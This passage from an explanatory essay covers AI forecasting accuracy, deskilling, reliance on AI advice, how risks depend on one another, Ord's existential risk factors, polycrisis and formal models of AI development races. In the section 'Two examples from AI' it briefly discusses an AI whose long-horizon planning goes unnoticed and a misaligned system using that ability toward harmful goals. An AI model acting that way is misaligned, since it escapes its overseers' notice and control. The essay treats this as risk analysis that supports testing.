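But the office's analysts also made mistakes before they had a model, so the £1 million is not the harm done by AI. That harm depends on how the model's errors compare with the analysts'. Pilditch said this himself, and it means that his third premise decides whether the whole argument holds.

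### How well AI now forecasts

The main test of how well language models forecast is ForecastBench, a continually updated set of questions about future events run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best language model in its sample had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

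AI systems matched superforecasters earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-platform questions, many of which require judgement about one-off events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had reported parity in November 2025, but on questions whose answers were already known, so a system searching the web might have found them.

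Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores from a few months later on ForecastBench's accuracy index, where always saying 50 per cent would score 50 and perfect foresight 100. The best specialised systems scored 68.8 and the typical superforecaster 68.9, so both were closer to the score for always saying 50 per cent than to perfect foresight. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. At least on those figures, an official who types a question into a general chatbot is consulting a less accurate forecaster than a superforecaster.

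Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The company objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. It adds that some systems may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

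The copying objection also applies to human forecasters. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026 and found none that clearly beat the market price it was given, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Neither people nor machines have shown much knowledge on these questions that the market lacked.

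Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professionals and automated forecasters (bots) answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, scoring each team on the probability it gave to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20.03 points a question, meaning they typically gave the true outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. They trailed by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, and the summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). This does not establish that the teams are equal, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. But two tests with different weaknesses now indicate that the gap has nearly closed.

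Policy decisions about wicked problems usually call for conditional forecasts. A minister, for example, may need to know whether rents will rise if the government caps them, and whether the cap would be the cause. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems had improved but still trailed the best people.

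Causal forecasts are harder to check because nobody observes what would have happened under the other policy. The institute's researchers are trying to get around this with a computer strategy game, in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. Their results will show whether a system can separate cause from coincidence in the game, though many more unexpected things can happen in a real economy.

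The third premise therefore no longer holds for clear questions about the near future, but it may still hold for the problems that most concerned Pilditch. His fourth factor also needs amending. He feared that models would become more convincing without becoming more accurate, but they have become much more accurate on ordinary forecasting questions.

### Loss of skill

Pilditch expected analysts who rely on AI to lose the ability to make their own forecasts and spot bad ones. Experiments on other tasks support part of this. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises randomised trials by Liu and colleagues, in which people who had brief AI help with mathematics or reading gave up sooner and did worse when they then worked alone. It also describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with access to AI understood an unfamiliar software library less well than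 those without it. According to *Brainrot* (2026), an overview of such research, the 52 participants in that trial were all novices.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out that neither trial establishes a lasting loss of skill. Moreover, the programmers were failing to learn a new skill, whereas Pilditch's analysts would be losing one they already had. Another experiment in the same summary, by Karny and colleagues, found that AI helped at the time and detected no decline afterwards.

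How people use AI help may matter more than whether they have it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period with access to a simulated AI assistant. People asked for more help when it cost less, and those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. Weaker solvers may ask more often, which would explain some of the difference. In the paper's statistical model, later skill depended more on how much reasoning people had kept doing themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

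The best-known evidence from working professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at several centres before and after AI assistance became routine. In procedures done without AI, the share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. If the drop reflects a loss of skill, it is alarming, because it amounts to about a fifth of detections.

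*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections to that reading. The patients seen before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they search. The study included only 19 doctors. The number of adenomas found per procedure also did not fall significantly, although one would expect it to if the doctors had become worse at seeing them. The study is weak evidence that the loss is real, but it is a reason to run better studies.

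Surveys suggest how the process might look to the people involved. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people through three survey rounds. The share who regarded AI as a normal tool for regular work rose from 19.0 to 65.2 per cent, and by the last round 74.0 per cent consulted it on difficult problems. Confidence was lower, at 63.6 per cent for solving complex problems alone and 59.1 per cent for checking the AI's answers to them. These figures are self-reports of habit and confidence, which can change without any change in skill.

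So AI use is linked to weaker unaided performance over short periods and in some tasks. Experiments like these can't test the next stage, in which an organisation lets its capacity for independent judgement decline over years. An organisation can also lose that capacity at once, without anyone's skill fading, by dismissing its analysts.

According to Harford, an office that buys its forecasts loses the discussion involved in making them, a loss that accuracy scores would not measure. Planning exercises make experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together, and Tetlock and his co-authors found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

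### Reliance on AI advice

Misplaced trust affects the trap when it changes what people do. Researchers therefore measure *over-reliance*, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI advice, and *under-reliance*, which is rejecting correct advice.

People can easily come to rely too much on AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could decline to answer questions. When nothing depended on accuracy, those with access to AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right. They must have given up some answers they knew or could have worked out for confident wrong ones. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people relied on the AI less and overrode it more often.

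AI advice still influences people when money is at stake. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 employed South Korean adults who had workplace pensions. Each chose a portfolio, received either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI, and could then revise the choice. The final portfolios reflected about 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations. This is similar to how people respond to human advisers, whose advice typically moves them about a third of the way towards the adviser's position. The participants combined the AI's advice with their own views, and it changed how much risk they took without making them any more efficient at bearing it.

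*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared versions of an interface for an AI that was right in 75 per cent of trials. People using one version overrode 43.8 per cent of the wrong advice and followed 67.8 per cent of the correct advice. People using another overrode only 35.4 per cent of the wrong advice but followed 77.4 per cent of the correct advice. The interface changed how willing people were to follow the AI, but did not make them better at telling when it was wrong.

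Across the whole experiment, people overrode the AI's wrong advice in 9.7 per cent of trials and its correct advice in 20.8 per cent. If every override of wrong advice led to the right answer, people were right 64 per cent of the time, and otherwise less often. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right 75 per cent of the time. Over-reliance was common in this experiment, but under-reliance did more damage.

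People do accept bad advice from AI, so the causal link from misplaced trust to error is sound. How often they accept it depends on the stakes and on how the advice is presented. To complete the loop, Pilditch also needs a link in the other direction, in which months of use without correction make people trust the tool more. Experiments that record how people respond to a piece of advice do not measure that effect.

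### If the AI forecasts better than the staff

If the third premise is entirely wrong and AI makes fewer errors than the people it replaces, trust in it is no longer misplaced and wide adoption prevents mistakes. The first five factors then mostly work in the organisation's favour, but the last two still do harm, as a variation on the earlier figures shows.

An office whose analysts get 12 per cent of 1,000 decisions a year wrong, at £10,000 an error, loses £1.2 million a year. An AI that gets 10 per cent wrong would cut the loss to £1 million if an error still cost £10,000, so the office should use it. But if every similar office uses the same system, they will make the same errors, and an error that all of them make may cost each one more. At £12,000 an error, the AI saves nothing. At £15,000, each office loses £1.5 million, more than it lost with its less accurate analysts. How often offices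 err together depends on how similar their systems' errors are. Pilditch expected models with similar designs and training data to produce similar advice, although the two leading models in the pension experiment gave substantively different recommendations from identical information.

The trap may also move to harder questions. An office can check whether a system correctly forecast next month's inflation, and present evidence suggests that trusting it on such questions will often be justified. Analysts may then ask it what a new tax would do over ten years, a question on which its skill is unproven and nobody will be able to check the answer. Pilditch anticipated this mistake when he described analysts who extend a tool to new tasks because it now seems able to handle them, and real competence on easy questions would make the mistake more tempting.

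Loss of skill becomes more likely as AI improves, because the office has less reason to keep human analysts. Whether this matters depends on how often the office gets questions the system can't answer reliably, and whether the remaining staff can recognise them.

### Using the same loops to spread good practice

Pilditch thought the trap could be avoided. The forces in his map, such as imitation and fear of falling behind, speed the spread of whatever practice people are copying. If a few respected organisations check their AI forecasts and visibly do better, others have the same reasons to copy them. He proposed three kinds of remedy that are meant to work together.

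**Awareness** means that developers, users and governments know how well AI handles uncertain questions and where it fails. Pilditch expected this to reduce misplaced trust, and with it several of the other factors. He warned that openness about AI use could backfire if people learned only that everyone else was using AI.

**Investigation** means comparing that performance with people's on problems of varying size and uncertainty. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments already do this for questions with clear answers. For problems without clear answers, Pilditch suggested that experts draw up model problems and judge the quality of the reasoning. He also wanted them to map the surrounding system to find where a small change would have a large effect.

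**Intervention** covers tools and rules. Developers could build in methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on how the system works. One method is *robust decision making*, in which people look for a policy that does acceptably well across many possible futures, rather than the one that does best in the most likely future. Another is *dynamic adaptive planning*, in which an organisation sets in advance the thresholds at which it will change course. Pilditch also proposed that users document which model they used and why, and that AI output carry stronger warnings on tasks where AI is prone to error.

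The experiments support some of these more than others. Paying people for accuracy reduced over-reliance, which suggests that making users answer for their decisions could work. Analysts can also keep more of their skill if the tool encourages them to notice how they use it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that this kind of feedback reduced how much thinking users handed over to an AI assistant.

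Warnings look less promising. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, about two in three overrides rejected correct advice, so a warning that made people override more often, without helping them choose when to do so, would have lowered their accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues describe how detailed explanations can also backfire by overloading busy users, who then accept whatever the AI recommends.

Several modest remedies can greatly reduce harm together because the factors multiply. If the number of ill-judged uses, the error rate and the harm per error each fall by a third, total harm falls by about 70 per cent. Weakening a loop reduces harm most when the loop is strong, as in the earlier fall from 10 to 5.

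Good practice faces the same obstacle that creates the trap. Where nobody can tell a good forecast from a bad one, other offices are no more likely to copy an office that forecasts well than one that forecasts badly. Benchmarks provide the missing feedback on questions whose answers will eventually be known. For other questions, robustness is more practical to test than accuracy, because an office can test a plan against a hundred imagined futures this year without waiting to see which one happens.

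## How one risk can depend on another

A harm that many conditions helped to bring about can become one of the conditions behind another harm. Suppose a riverside town has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flood next year and a 10 per cent chance of a long power cut. The two risks are *independent* if news of a flood would give nobody a reason to change their estimate for the power cut. With *F* for the flood and *C* for the power cut, independence means that

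P(*C* | *F*) = P(*C*).

The left side is a *conditional probability*, the chance of a power cut in years that have a flood. If it differs from the overall chance of a power cut, the two risks are statistically dependent.

Statistical dependence always runs in both directions. If power cuts are more common in flood years, floods are also more common in years with power cuts. Causal dependence can run in only one direction. Water in a substation causes a power cut, but a power cut does not cause the river to flood. The town council needs to know about causal dependence to decide whether a flood wall would also protect the power supply. The relevant figure is the chance of a power cut if the town prevents floods, which researchers on causation write as P(*C* | do(no *F*)). This can differ from the chance of a power cut in years that happen to have no flood, because those years may also have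 had calmer weather.

### Forms of dependence

A winter storm can swell a town's river and bring down its power lines. This makes the storm a *common cause*, a factor that raises the probability of two or more harms. The town will tend to have floods and power cuts in the same years even if neither affects the other.

In a *domino effect*, one harm makes a second more likely, but the second does not affect the first. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the coast of Japan set off a tsunami. The water came over the sea walls at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and disrupted its emergency generators and cooling systems, and three reactors melted down over three days.

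Two harms can also reinforce each other. If a power cut stops the town's drainage pumps, the water rises further and reaches more substations, which makes the power cut longer. The total effect of such a feedback loop depends on how much an increase in one harm leads, through the other, to a further increase in the first.

Even when two harms have separate origins, one can weaken the capacity to respond to the other. This can make the second harm worse without making it more likely. When Covid-19 reached East Africa, desert locusts had been spreading there since 2019. The pandemic disrupted supplies of pesticide and equipment, so governments found the swarms harder to control.

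Risks can also *offset* each other, so that less of one means more of another. Israel once relied on imported water and now exports it, thanks to desalination plants. A drought threatens its supply less than before, but a breakdown or attack at the plants would do more damage.

### Two risks of 10 per cent

If the flood and the power cut are independent, both happen in 1 per cent of years (10 per cent of 10 per cent). The chance of at least one is the sum of the two probabilities minus the chance of both, which the sum counts twice. That gives 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 per cent.

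Now suppose that storms are a common cause of both harms. One year in five has a stormy winter, and in those years each harm has a 40 per cent chance, compared with 2.5 per cent in other years. Each still has a 10 per cent chance overall, because 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 10. Both happen in 16 per cent of stormy years and almost never in other years, which comes to 3.25 per cent of all years. The chance of at least one falls to 10 + 10 − 3.25 = 16.75 per cent.

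Suppose instead that there is a domino effect, and a flood raises the chance of a power cut from 10 to 40 per cent. Both now happen in 4 per cent of years. The chance of at least one stays at 19 per cent, because the extra power cuts all come in years that already have a flood. When there would otherwise be no power cut, a flood has a one in three chance of causing one. If power cuts can also cause floods with the same probability, both happen in 7 per cent of years.

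| How the risks are related | Flood | Power cut | Both | At least one | Harms per 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 10% | 1% | 19% | 20 |
| Common cause | 10% | 10% | 3.25% | 16.75% | 20 |
| Domino effect | 10% | 13% | 4% | 19% | 23 |
| Mutual reinforcement | 13% | 13% | 7% | 19% | 26 |
| Never in the same year | 10% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 20 |

With the common cause, the town should still expect 20 harms a century, as it would if the risks were independent, but floods and power cuts happen in the same year more than three times as often. A council whose emergency crews can handle only one disaster at a time therefore has a reason to hire more. Although power cuts happen in 32.5 per cent of flood years, a flood wall would not prevent them, because the storm would bring down the lines whether or not the river flooded.

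Removing the storms would leave 5 harms a century, while preventing every flood but nothing else would leave 10. Nobody can remove storms, but people can change some other common causes, such as a maintenance budget cut that affects both the river banks and the power lines.

The domino effect also means that ranking risks by probability can understate the benefit of preventing one of them. Power cuts rank above floods, at 13 per cent against 10, but preventing every flood would avert as many harms as preventing every power cut. Each would avert 13 a century, because the 10 floods cause 3 of the power cuts. If floods could set off two more kinds of harm in the same way, preventing them would avert 19. The council could also raise the substation above the flood level, which would avert the 3 power cuts caused by floods and might cost much less than a wall.

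Dependence matters more when harms are worse together. Suppose each harm costs £10 million if it happens alone, but the two cost £15 million each if the crews have to deal with both. The expected yearly loss is £2.1 million if the risks are independent, about £2.3 million with the common cause and £2.7 million with the domino effect.

### Ord's existential risk factors

For existential catastrophes, the chance of at least one matters more than the chance of both, because a second catastrophe would have nothing left to destroy after human extinction. If the two 10 per cent risks were existential, a common cause that left each at 10 per cent would slightly improve matters by lowering the chance of at least one from 19 to 16.75 per cent.

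In chapter 6 of *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord wanted to see how existential risks compare, "how they combine, what they have in common" and which deserve priority (quoted in *A Critique of The Precipice*). He measured each risk by how much it contributed to total existential risk. The encyclopaedia entry *Total existential risk* explains that this works if all existential catastrophes are about equally bad, because the risks then differ only in probability. Extinction and permanent collapse may differ in value, but any difference is small compared with how much worse both are than a flourishing future.

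The entry gives two exceptions. First, a future full of suffering could be much worse than extinction. Second, a technology such as AI may raise the risk but also make the future better if humanity survives, and the total leaves out that benefit.

Ord's *existential risk factors* are conditions that raise the total, whether or not they could destroy humanity directly. He borrowed the approach from public health, where researchers count deaths by disease but also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. In the notation used for the flood wall, with *X* for an existential catastrophe within a century, a factor contributes

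P(*X*) − P(*X* | do(no factor)).

Toby Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he guessed that eliminating the chance of such a war would remove about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century. He put the total risk at one in six, so by his estimate war contributes about 1.7 percentage points. That is far more than asteroids contribute, though people who worry about extinction may more readily see asteroid research as their kind of work. He guessed that climate change, as a risk factor, contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, mainly by straining relations between countries and using up their capacity to solve other problems.

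The contributions of different factors may not add up to the total, because factors can overlap, as the causes of the van crashes did. This is true even of independent risks. Removing a 10 per cent risk lowers the total risk by 9 percentage points if the only other risk is 10 per cent, but by only 5 points if the other is 50 per cent, because humanity would more often have succumbed to the other anyway.

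Ord was sceptical of stories about "double catastrophes", in which two disasters together do what neither could do alone. If two independent events each have a one in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both happening is one in 10,000. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that such stories may seem more likely than they are because each added detail makes them more vivid but less probable. Ord thought this was possible, but he distrusted arguments that explain away the other side's view as bias.

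He accepted that correlation could change the result, and for rare events the change can be large. Suppose a common cause is present 2 per cent of the time and gives each of two disasters a 40 per cent chance when present. If each disaster still has a one in 100 chance overall, the chance of both is about one in 310, rather than the one in 10,000 it would be if they were independent. But the cause has to be very powerful, making each disaster about 200 times as likely as it would otherwise be. A large nuclear war might be powerful enough, but an economic slump probably would not be.

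Ord also gave a reason to look first at links to the largest risks. Suppose extreme climate change has a one in 20 chance of happening and would multiply the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic by ten. He estimated that risk at about one in 10,000 a century, so the link adds 0.0045 percentage points. If moderate climate change raised a 10 per cent risk by a tenth, to 11 per cent, it would add one percentage point, over 200 times as much. He invited others to construct more alarming cases. He also told 80,000 Hours that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk thought climate change more dangerous than he did, largely because of such indirect effects.

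The figures are personal guesses, and events have changed some of the judgements behind them. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord quotes his earlier view that a war between great powers within the decade seemed "almost unthinkable". Russia then invaded Ukraine, which he thinks brought nuclear powers much closer to war. The invasion also left the United States and Russia needing to replace their last nuclear arms treaty while on opposite sides of a proxy war. This is a plausible case of one danger weakening the cooperation that limits another.

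Ord worried that people would use the concept to justify whatever they already wanted to do, because almost any good cause, from better schools to world peace, could reduce existential risk by some route. His formula requires them to estimate how much the risk would fall, but people can overestimate the reduction for causes they like.

### Three pathways between crises

Some researchers study crises that have already become linked. Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word *polycrisis* in the 1990s, and it became fashionable at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) tried to make the term precise in *Global polycrisis*, defining a global polycrisis as the "causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that significantly worsens humanity's prospects.

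In their model, a single crisis occurs when *stresses* slowly make a system less stable and a *trigger* then pushes it out of balance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had accumulated opaque investments backed by overpriced houses and had become dependent on one another's balance sheets. These were the stresses, and the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers was the trigger. Neither the stresses nor the trigger would have been enough alone, so they are joint causes.

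Crises in different systems can connect by three pathways. *Common stresses* weaken several systems at once, as when an ageing population strains both hospitals and public finances. In *domino effects*, a crisis in one system adds to the stresses on another, triggers a crisis there or changes the course of one already under way. In *feedbacks between systems*, a crisis in one system affects others, and those effects come back to the first. One event can also act as a common trigger, setting off crises in several systems that were already under stress.

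All of these appear in their account of Covid-19, the war in Ukraine and climate change. The pandemic overloaded hospitals, which made the pandemic worse. Governments spent heavily to protect people's incomes, which contributed to inflation. Russia's invasion in 2022 and the sanctions that followed were a common trigger for crises in energy and food. Climate change affects both pandemics and war. Warming disrupts habitats and brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, whose viruses may start the next pandemic, and it may increase conflict over water and food. War also takes money and attention away from climate policy.

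On Lawrence and colleagues' map of these links, the pandemic affects many other problems, and many problems affect inflation. The map helps someone look for places to intervene, but it does not show how much each cause contributed. A finance minister who wanted to know how much prices would have risen without the war, for example, would find one arrow from the war and another from the pandemic, but no estimate of the size of either effect. Lawrence and colleagues also extend the map into the future, where they call the outcomes somewhat speculative.

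Lawrence and colleagues are even more speculative about a wider loop, in which economic turmoil helps nationalist leaders win power, the leaders withdraw from international cooperation, and the loss of trade and joint action causes more turmoil. They say that the domestic part of this loop has operated in seven countries, including Venezuela, Turkey and Sri Lanka. These examples show that it can happen, but not how often turmoil leads to such a government, because they include only countries where it did.

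### Objections to polycrisis

Lawrence and colleagues agree with critics that intersecting crises have happened before, such as the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008–09, which coincided with rising food prices and unrest. But they argue that today's crisis is unprecedented because people are pushing the climate and ecosystems out of their former balance and because the world is far more connected. The value of world trade in goods, for example, rose twelvefold between 1980 and 2022.

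That figure includes inflation, so it overstates the growth in trade. More trade can also reduce a risk, because a country whose harvest fails can buy grain elsewhere. A highly connected world may therefore suffer fewer local famines but be more exposed to a shock that affects every supplier. The evidence on trade supports the claim that shocks have more ways to spread, but it doesn't show whether they do more harm overall.

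Other critics say that "polycrisis" hides political causes. They argue that describing crises as entangled lets people avoid asking who profited from the arrangements that produced them, and they found it telling that the word caught on among the business leaders at Davos. Lawrence and colleagues reply that arguments about the word distract from understanding the crises. They also point to political causes themselves, blaming free-market policies for removing social and environmental safeguards and for making economies more connected and more alike. But their framework does not require other analysts to look for such causes. An analyst can enter "inequality" as a stress without saying which laws or owners increased it.

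They also reject the charge that they are neo-Malthusian, or that they put too much weight on population growth and scarce resources. Some of the stresses they describe do concern scarcity, but others concern debt, inequality and ideology.

The authors limit the concept, since it would be of little use if it linked everything. They exclude crises that merely happen at the same time, and they say that not every crisis has a significant connection to every other. They think two linked systems can be studied well without the term. It becomes more useful with more systems, because the number of possible links grows quickly. Two systems have two possible one-way links between them, while the eight global systems in their scheme have 56.

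Crises can also make later ones easier to handle. According to Ord, the fastest vaccine before Covid-19 had taken ten years to develop, whereas several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, including the first successful mRNA vaccines. Yet he was disappointed by how little Britain and the United States then spent on preparing for future pandemics. A map of how risks affect one another would miss the progress in vaccines if it showed only the ways that one crisis makes another worse.

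### Two examples from AI

*Discussion of Connections Between Risks*, part of an AI safety textbook, warns against addressing each AI risk in isolation because different types of risk reinforce each other. Pilditch explains two such connections in detail. Both start from the trap he described, in which organisations rely on AI to reason under uncertainty without knowing how well it does so.

Pilditch calls this ignorance a "parent cause" of two dangers. Developers who do not test how a model reasons would miss both. Users may act on bad advice from a model that reasons badly about uncertain futures. A model that reasons well about them may have acquired *long-horizon planning*, the ability to make and adapt many-step plans in different fields without relying on trial and error. Pilditch regards that ability as a condition for existential risk from misaligned AI, since a system with harmful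 goals could use it to pursue them more effectively.

The two dangers also offset each other. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is equally likely to reason badly or well, and that without testing there is a 20 per cent chance of serious harm in either case, from bad advice if it reasons badly and from undetected planning if it reasons well. Each danger then carries a 10 per cent risk, and because the two never occur together, the total risk is 20 per cent. If the developer improves the model until it is 90 per cent likely to reason well, the risk from bad advice falls to 2 per cent, but the risk from undetected planning rises to 18 per cent, so the total does not change. If testing halves the chance of harm in both cases, the total falls to 10 per cent.

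This is a good argument for testing, although one test may not be enough for both dangers. A forecasting benchmark measures how well a system predicts events, but planning also requires choosing actions and revising them when something goes wrong. Now that the best systems roughly match superforecasters on questions with clear answers, undetected planning deserves a larger share of attention than it did when Pilditch wrote, at least where forecasting ability is what limits planning.

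Ignorance is a parent cause of both dangers, but it contributes to each differently. It prevents people from noticing and responding to a model's ability to plan, though it does not create that ability. It contributes more directly to harm from bad advice, by leading people to use a tool they would otherwise avoid.

Pilditch's other example is automated science, in which AI systems propose hypotheses, test them and revise them without human help. Early successes may lead people to trust the results and check fewer of them. False findings then enter the body of knowledge that governments, companies and other AI systems use. A ministry planning food production for a drier climate might follow the evidence correctly and still choose the wrong crop because an automated study contained an error about soil chemistry. If many research groups use similar models, they may also overlook the same possibilities.

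Automation can greatly strain checking even if the machines are no less accurate than people. A hypothetical field produces 1,000 findings a year, of which 10 per cent are false. Its scientists check them all and catch 80 of the 100 false ones, so about 2 per cent of the findings they accept are false. Automation then raises output to 10,000 findings with the same error rate, but the scientists can still check only 1,000. They again catch about 80 false findings and the other 920 get through, so more than 9 per cent of the accepted findings are now false.

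The habits that produce the trap, such as misplaced trust and weaker oversight, could in turn damage automated science. But Pilditch thought science was in a better position than policy, because experiments can refute hypotheses. He expected the most trouble in complex and theoretical fields, where errors are harder to notice. In the example, automating some of the checks would help if the checking system did not share the blind spots of the system that made the findings.

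### Evidence for the links

The evidence for a link is strongest where people can follow the mechanism step by step. At Fukushima, they can trace how the water reached the equipment and why the reactors then overheated. Nobody can trace the effect of the war in Ukraine on a particular election this way, because too much else was happening.

Lawrence and colleagues say that today's crises are certainly connected, "although exactly how remains unclear". Part of their case is that the crises seem to be happening at the same time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if ten kinds of crisis were independent and each struck in one year out of five, three or more would still strike together in about one year in three. To show that crises are becoming synchronised, researchers would have to count them by a fixed definition over many decades and find more bunching than would be expected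 by chance. Even then, the bunching could come from a common cause or from one crisis setting off another.

The World Economic Forum has published maps of connections between global risks since 2007. Its 2023 edition identified state collapse, the erosion of social cohesion, the collapse of an important supply chain, war between states and the cost of living as the most connected risks. Lawrence and colleagues write that the maps use survey data from leaders and experts in the business community, and that a line between two risks means they are likely to appear together. Such a line does not show that one risk causes the other.

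Respondents in the riverside town could truthfully report that floods and power cuts go together. Their map would look the same whether storms caused both or floods caused the power cuts, so the council would still not know whether to build the wall. The maps also leave out offsetting risks, and each edition shows the connections at one moment, not how they change as crises unfold.

The results also depend on who is asked. When other researchers asked scientists about the same global risks, the scientists generally rated them as more likely and more harmful than the Forum's respondents had. That comparison covered only the risks, not the links between them, but there is no obvious reason why opinions about the links would be more reliable. The maps are a reasonable way to find connections worth investigating, but a poor basis for deciding how much money to spend on each.

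For AI, much of the evidence consists of arguments about mechanisms. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that different routes to catastrophe can interact, and that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on the same models. They object to combining the routes in one universal risk equation, because misuse, misalignment and unsafe deployment need not share causes or remedies. They also insist that every step in a route needs its own evidence, because strong evidence for one step does not establish the others. If a route depends on four steps, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of being real, the whole route has only about a 24 per cent chance of being real.

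Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step in one route to harm reduces the risk from that route but may leave other routes open. If the town builds its wall, the river can no longer reach the substation, but a storm can still bring down the power lines.

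## Competition as a cause shared by several risks

Writers on AI risk cite competition more often than any other structural factor. It could be a common cause that raises the risks of accidents, misuse and war together, just as one storm can cause both a flood and a power cut. If so, easing competition would reduce all three risks.

### Three harms from one race

Competition could cause accidents by leading firms to shorten their tests. In one hypothetical case, a firm skips two months of testing because a rival is about to launch.

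Competition could increase misuse by spreading capabilities faster. A company that trails the leader may publish its model's weights to win users, which gives attackers the model along with everyone else. Kilian adds that open release can let less responsible states skip years of work. A state that rushes such a model into its defences then depends on the safety standards of a developer it may know little about.

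The fear of falling behind could make war more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Work knew that such weapons could fail, but he expected to accept that danger if the alternative was losing.

In Kilian's account, companies and states speed each other up. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, deepened American distrust. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, which created a black market in chips and pushed China to build up its own production. Governments in a hurry also buy from the leading companies, so they come to depend on a few suppliers and make those suppliers stronger.

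Chip controls could also weaken this loop by slowing one competitor enough for the other to take its time. Kilian's examples show that both sides reacted, but not how strong the loop is.

### A formal race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and each team chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

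A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams, none of which knows how capable anyone is, all take the same precautions. One of them considers lowering its precautions by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost comes in the one case in *n* when it would have won anyway and now runs an extra risk of disaster, which makes *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

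*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete precautions if the formula gives 1 or more. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

With two teams and *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, precautions settle at 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80 per cent do. Halving *e*, the enmity between teams, lowers the disaster rate to 60 per cent for five teams and to zero for two. Doubling *µ* has the same effect, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage relative to skill.

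Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. If the two teams learn their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak cuts back more on safety. The chance is also 67 per cent if they know each other's capabilities as well, because a leader with a close rival then takes more risks. This weakens the case for openness as a remedy, although secrecy would make it harder for teams to trust each other or check an agreement.

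The model assumes that there is one race with one winner and that only the winner's precautions matter. It shows how sensible teams could produce a disaster that none of them wants. Its percentages depend on numbers that nobody has measured.

### Two developers and a choice about testing

A simpler example of the same problem has two developers, who each decide whether to test fully or cut testing. Suppose finishing first is worth 100 to a developer and finishing second is worth nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts testing, it is certain to win. A fully tested system is safe, but an untested one may cause a disaster that lowers each developer's payoff by 100. The table gives one developer's average payoff at two levels of this risk.

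| Its choice | Rival's choice | 10% chance of disaster | 30% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Test | 50 | 50 |
| Cut | Test | 80 | 40 |
| Test | Cut | −10 | −30 |
| Cut | Cut | 35 | 5 |

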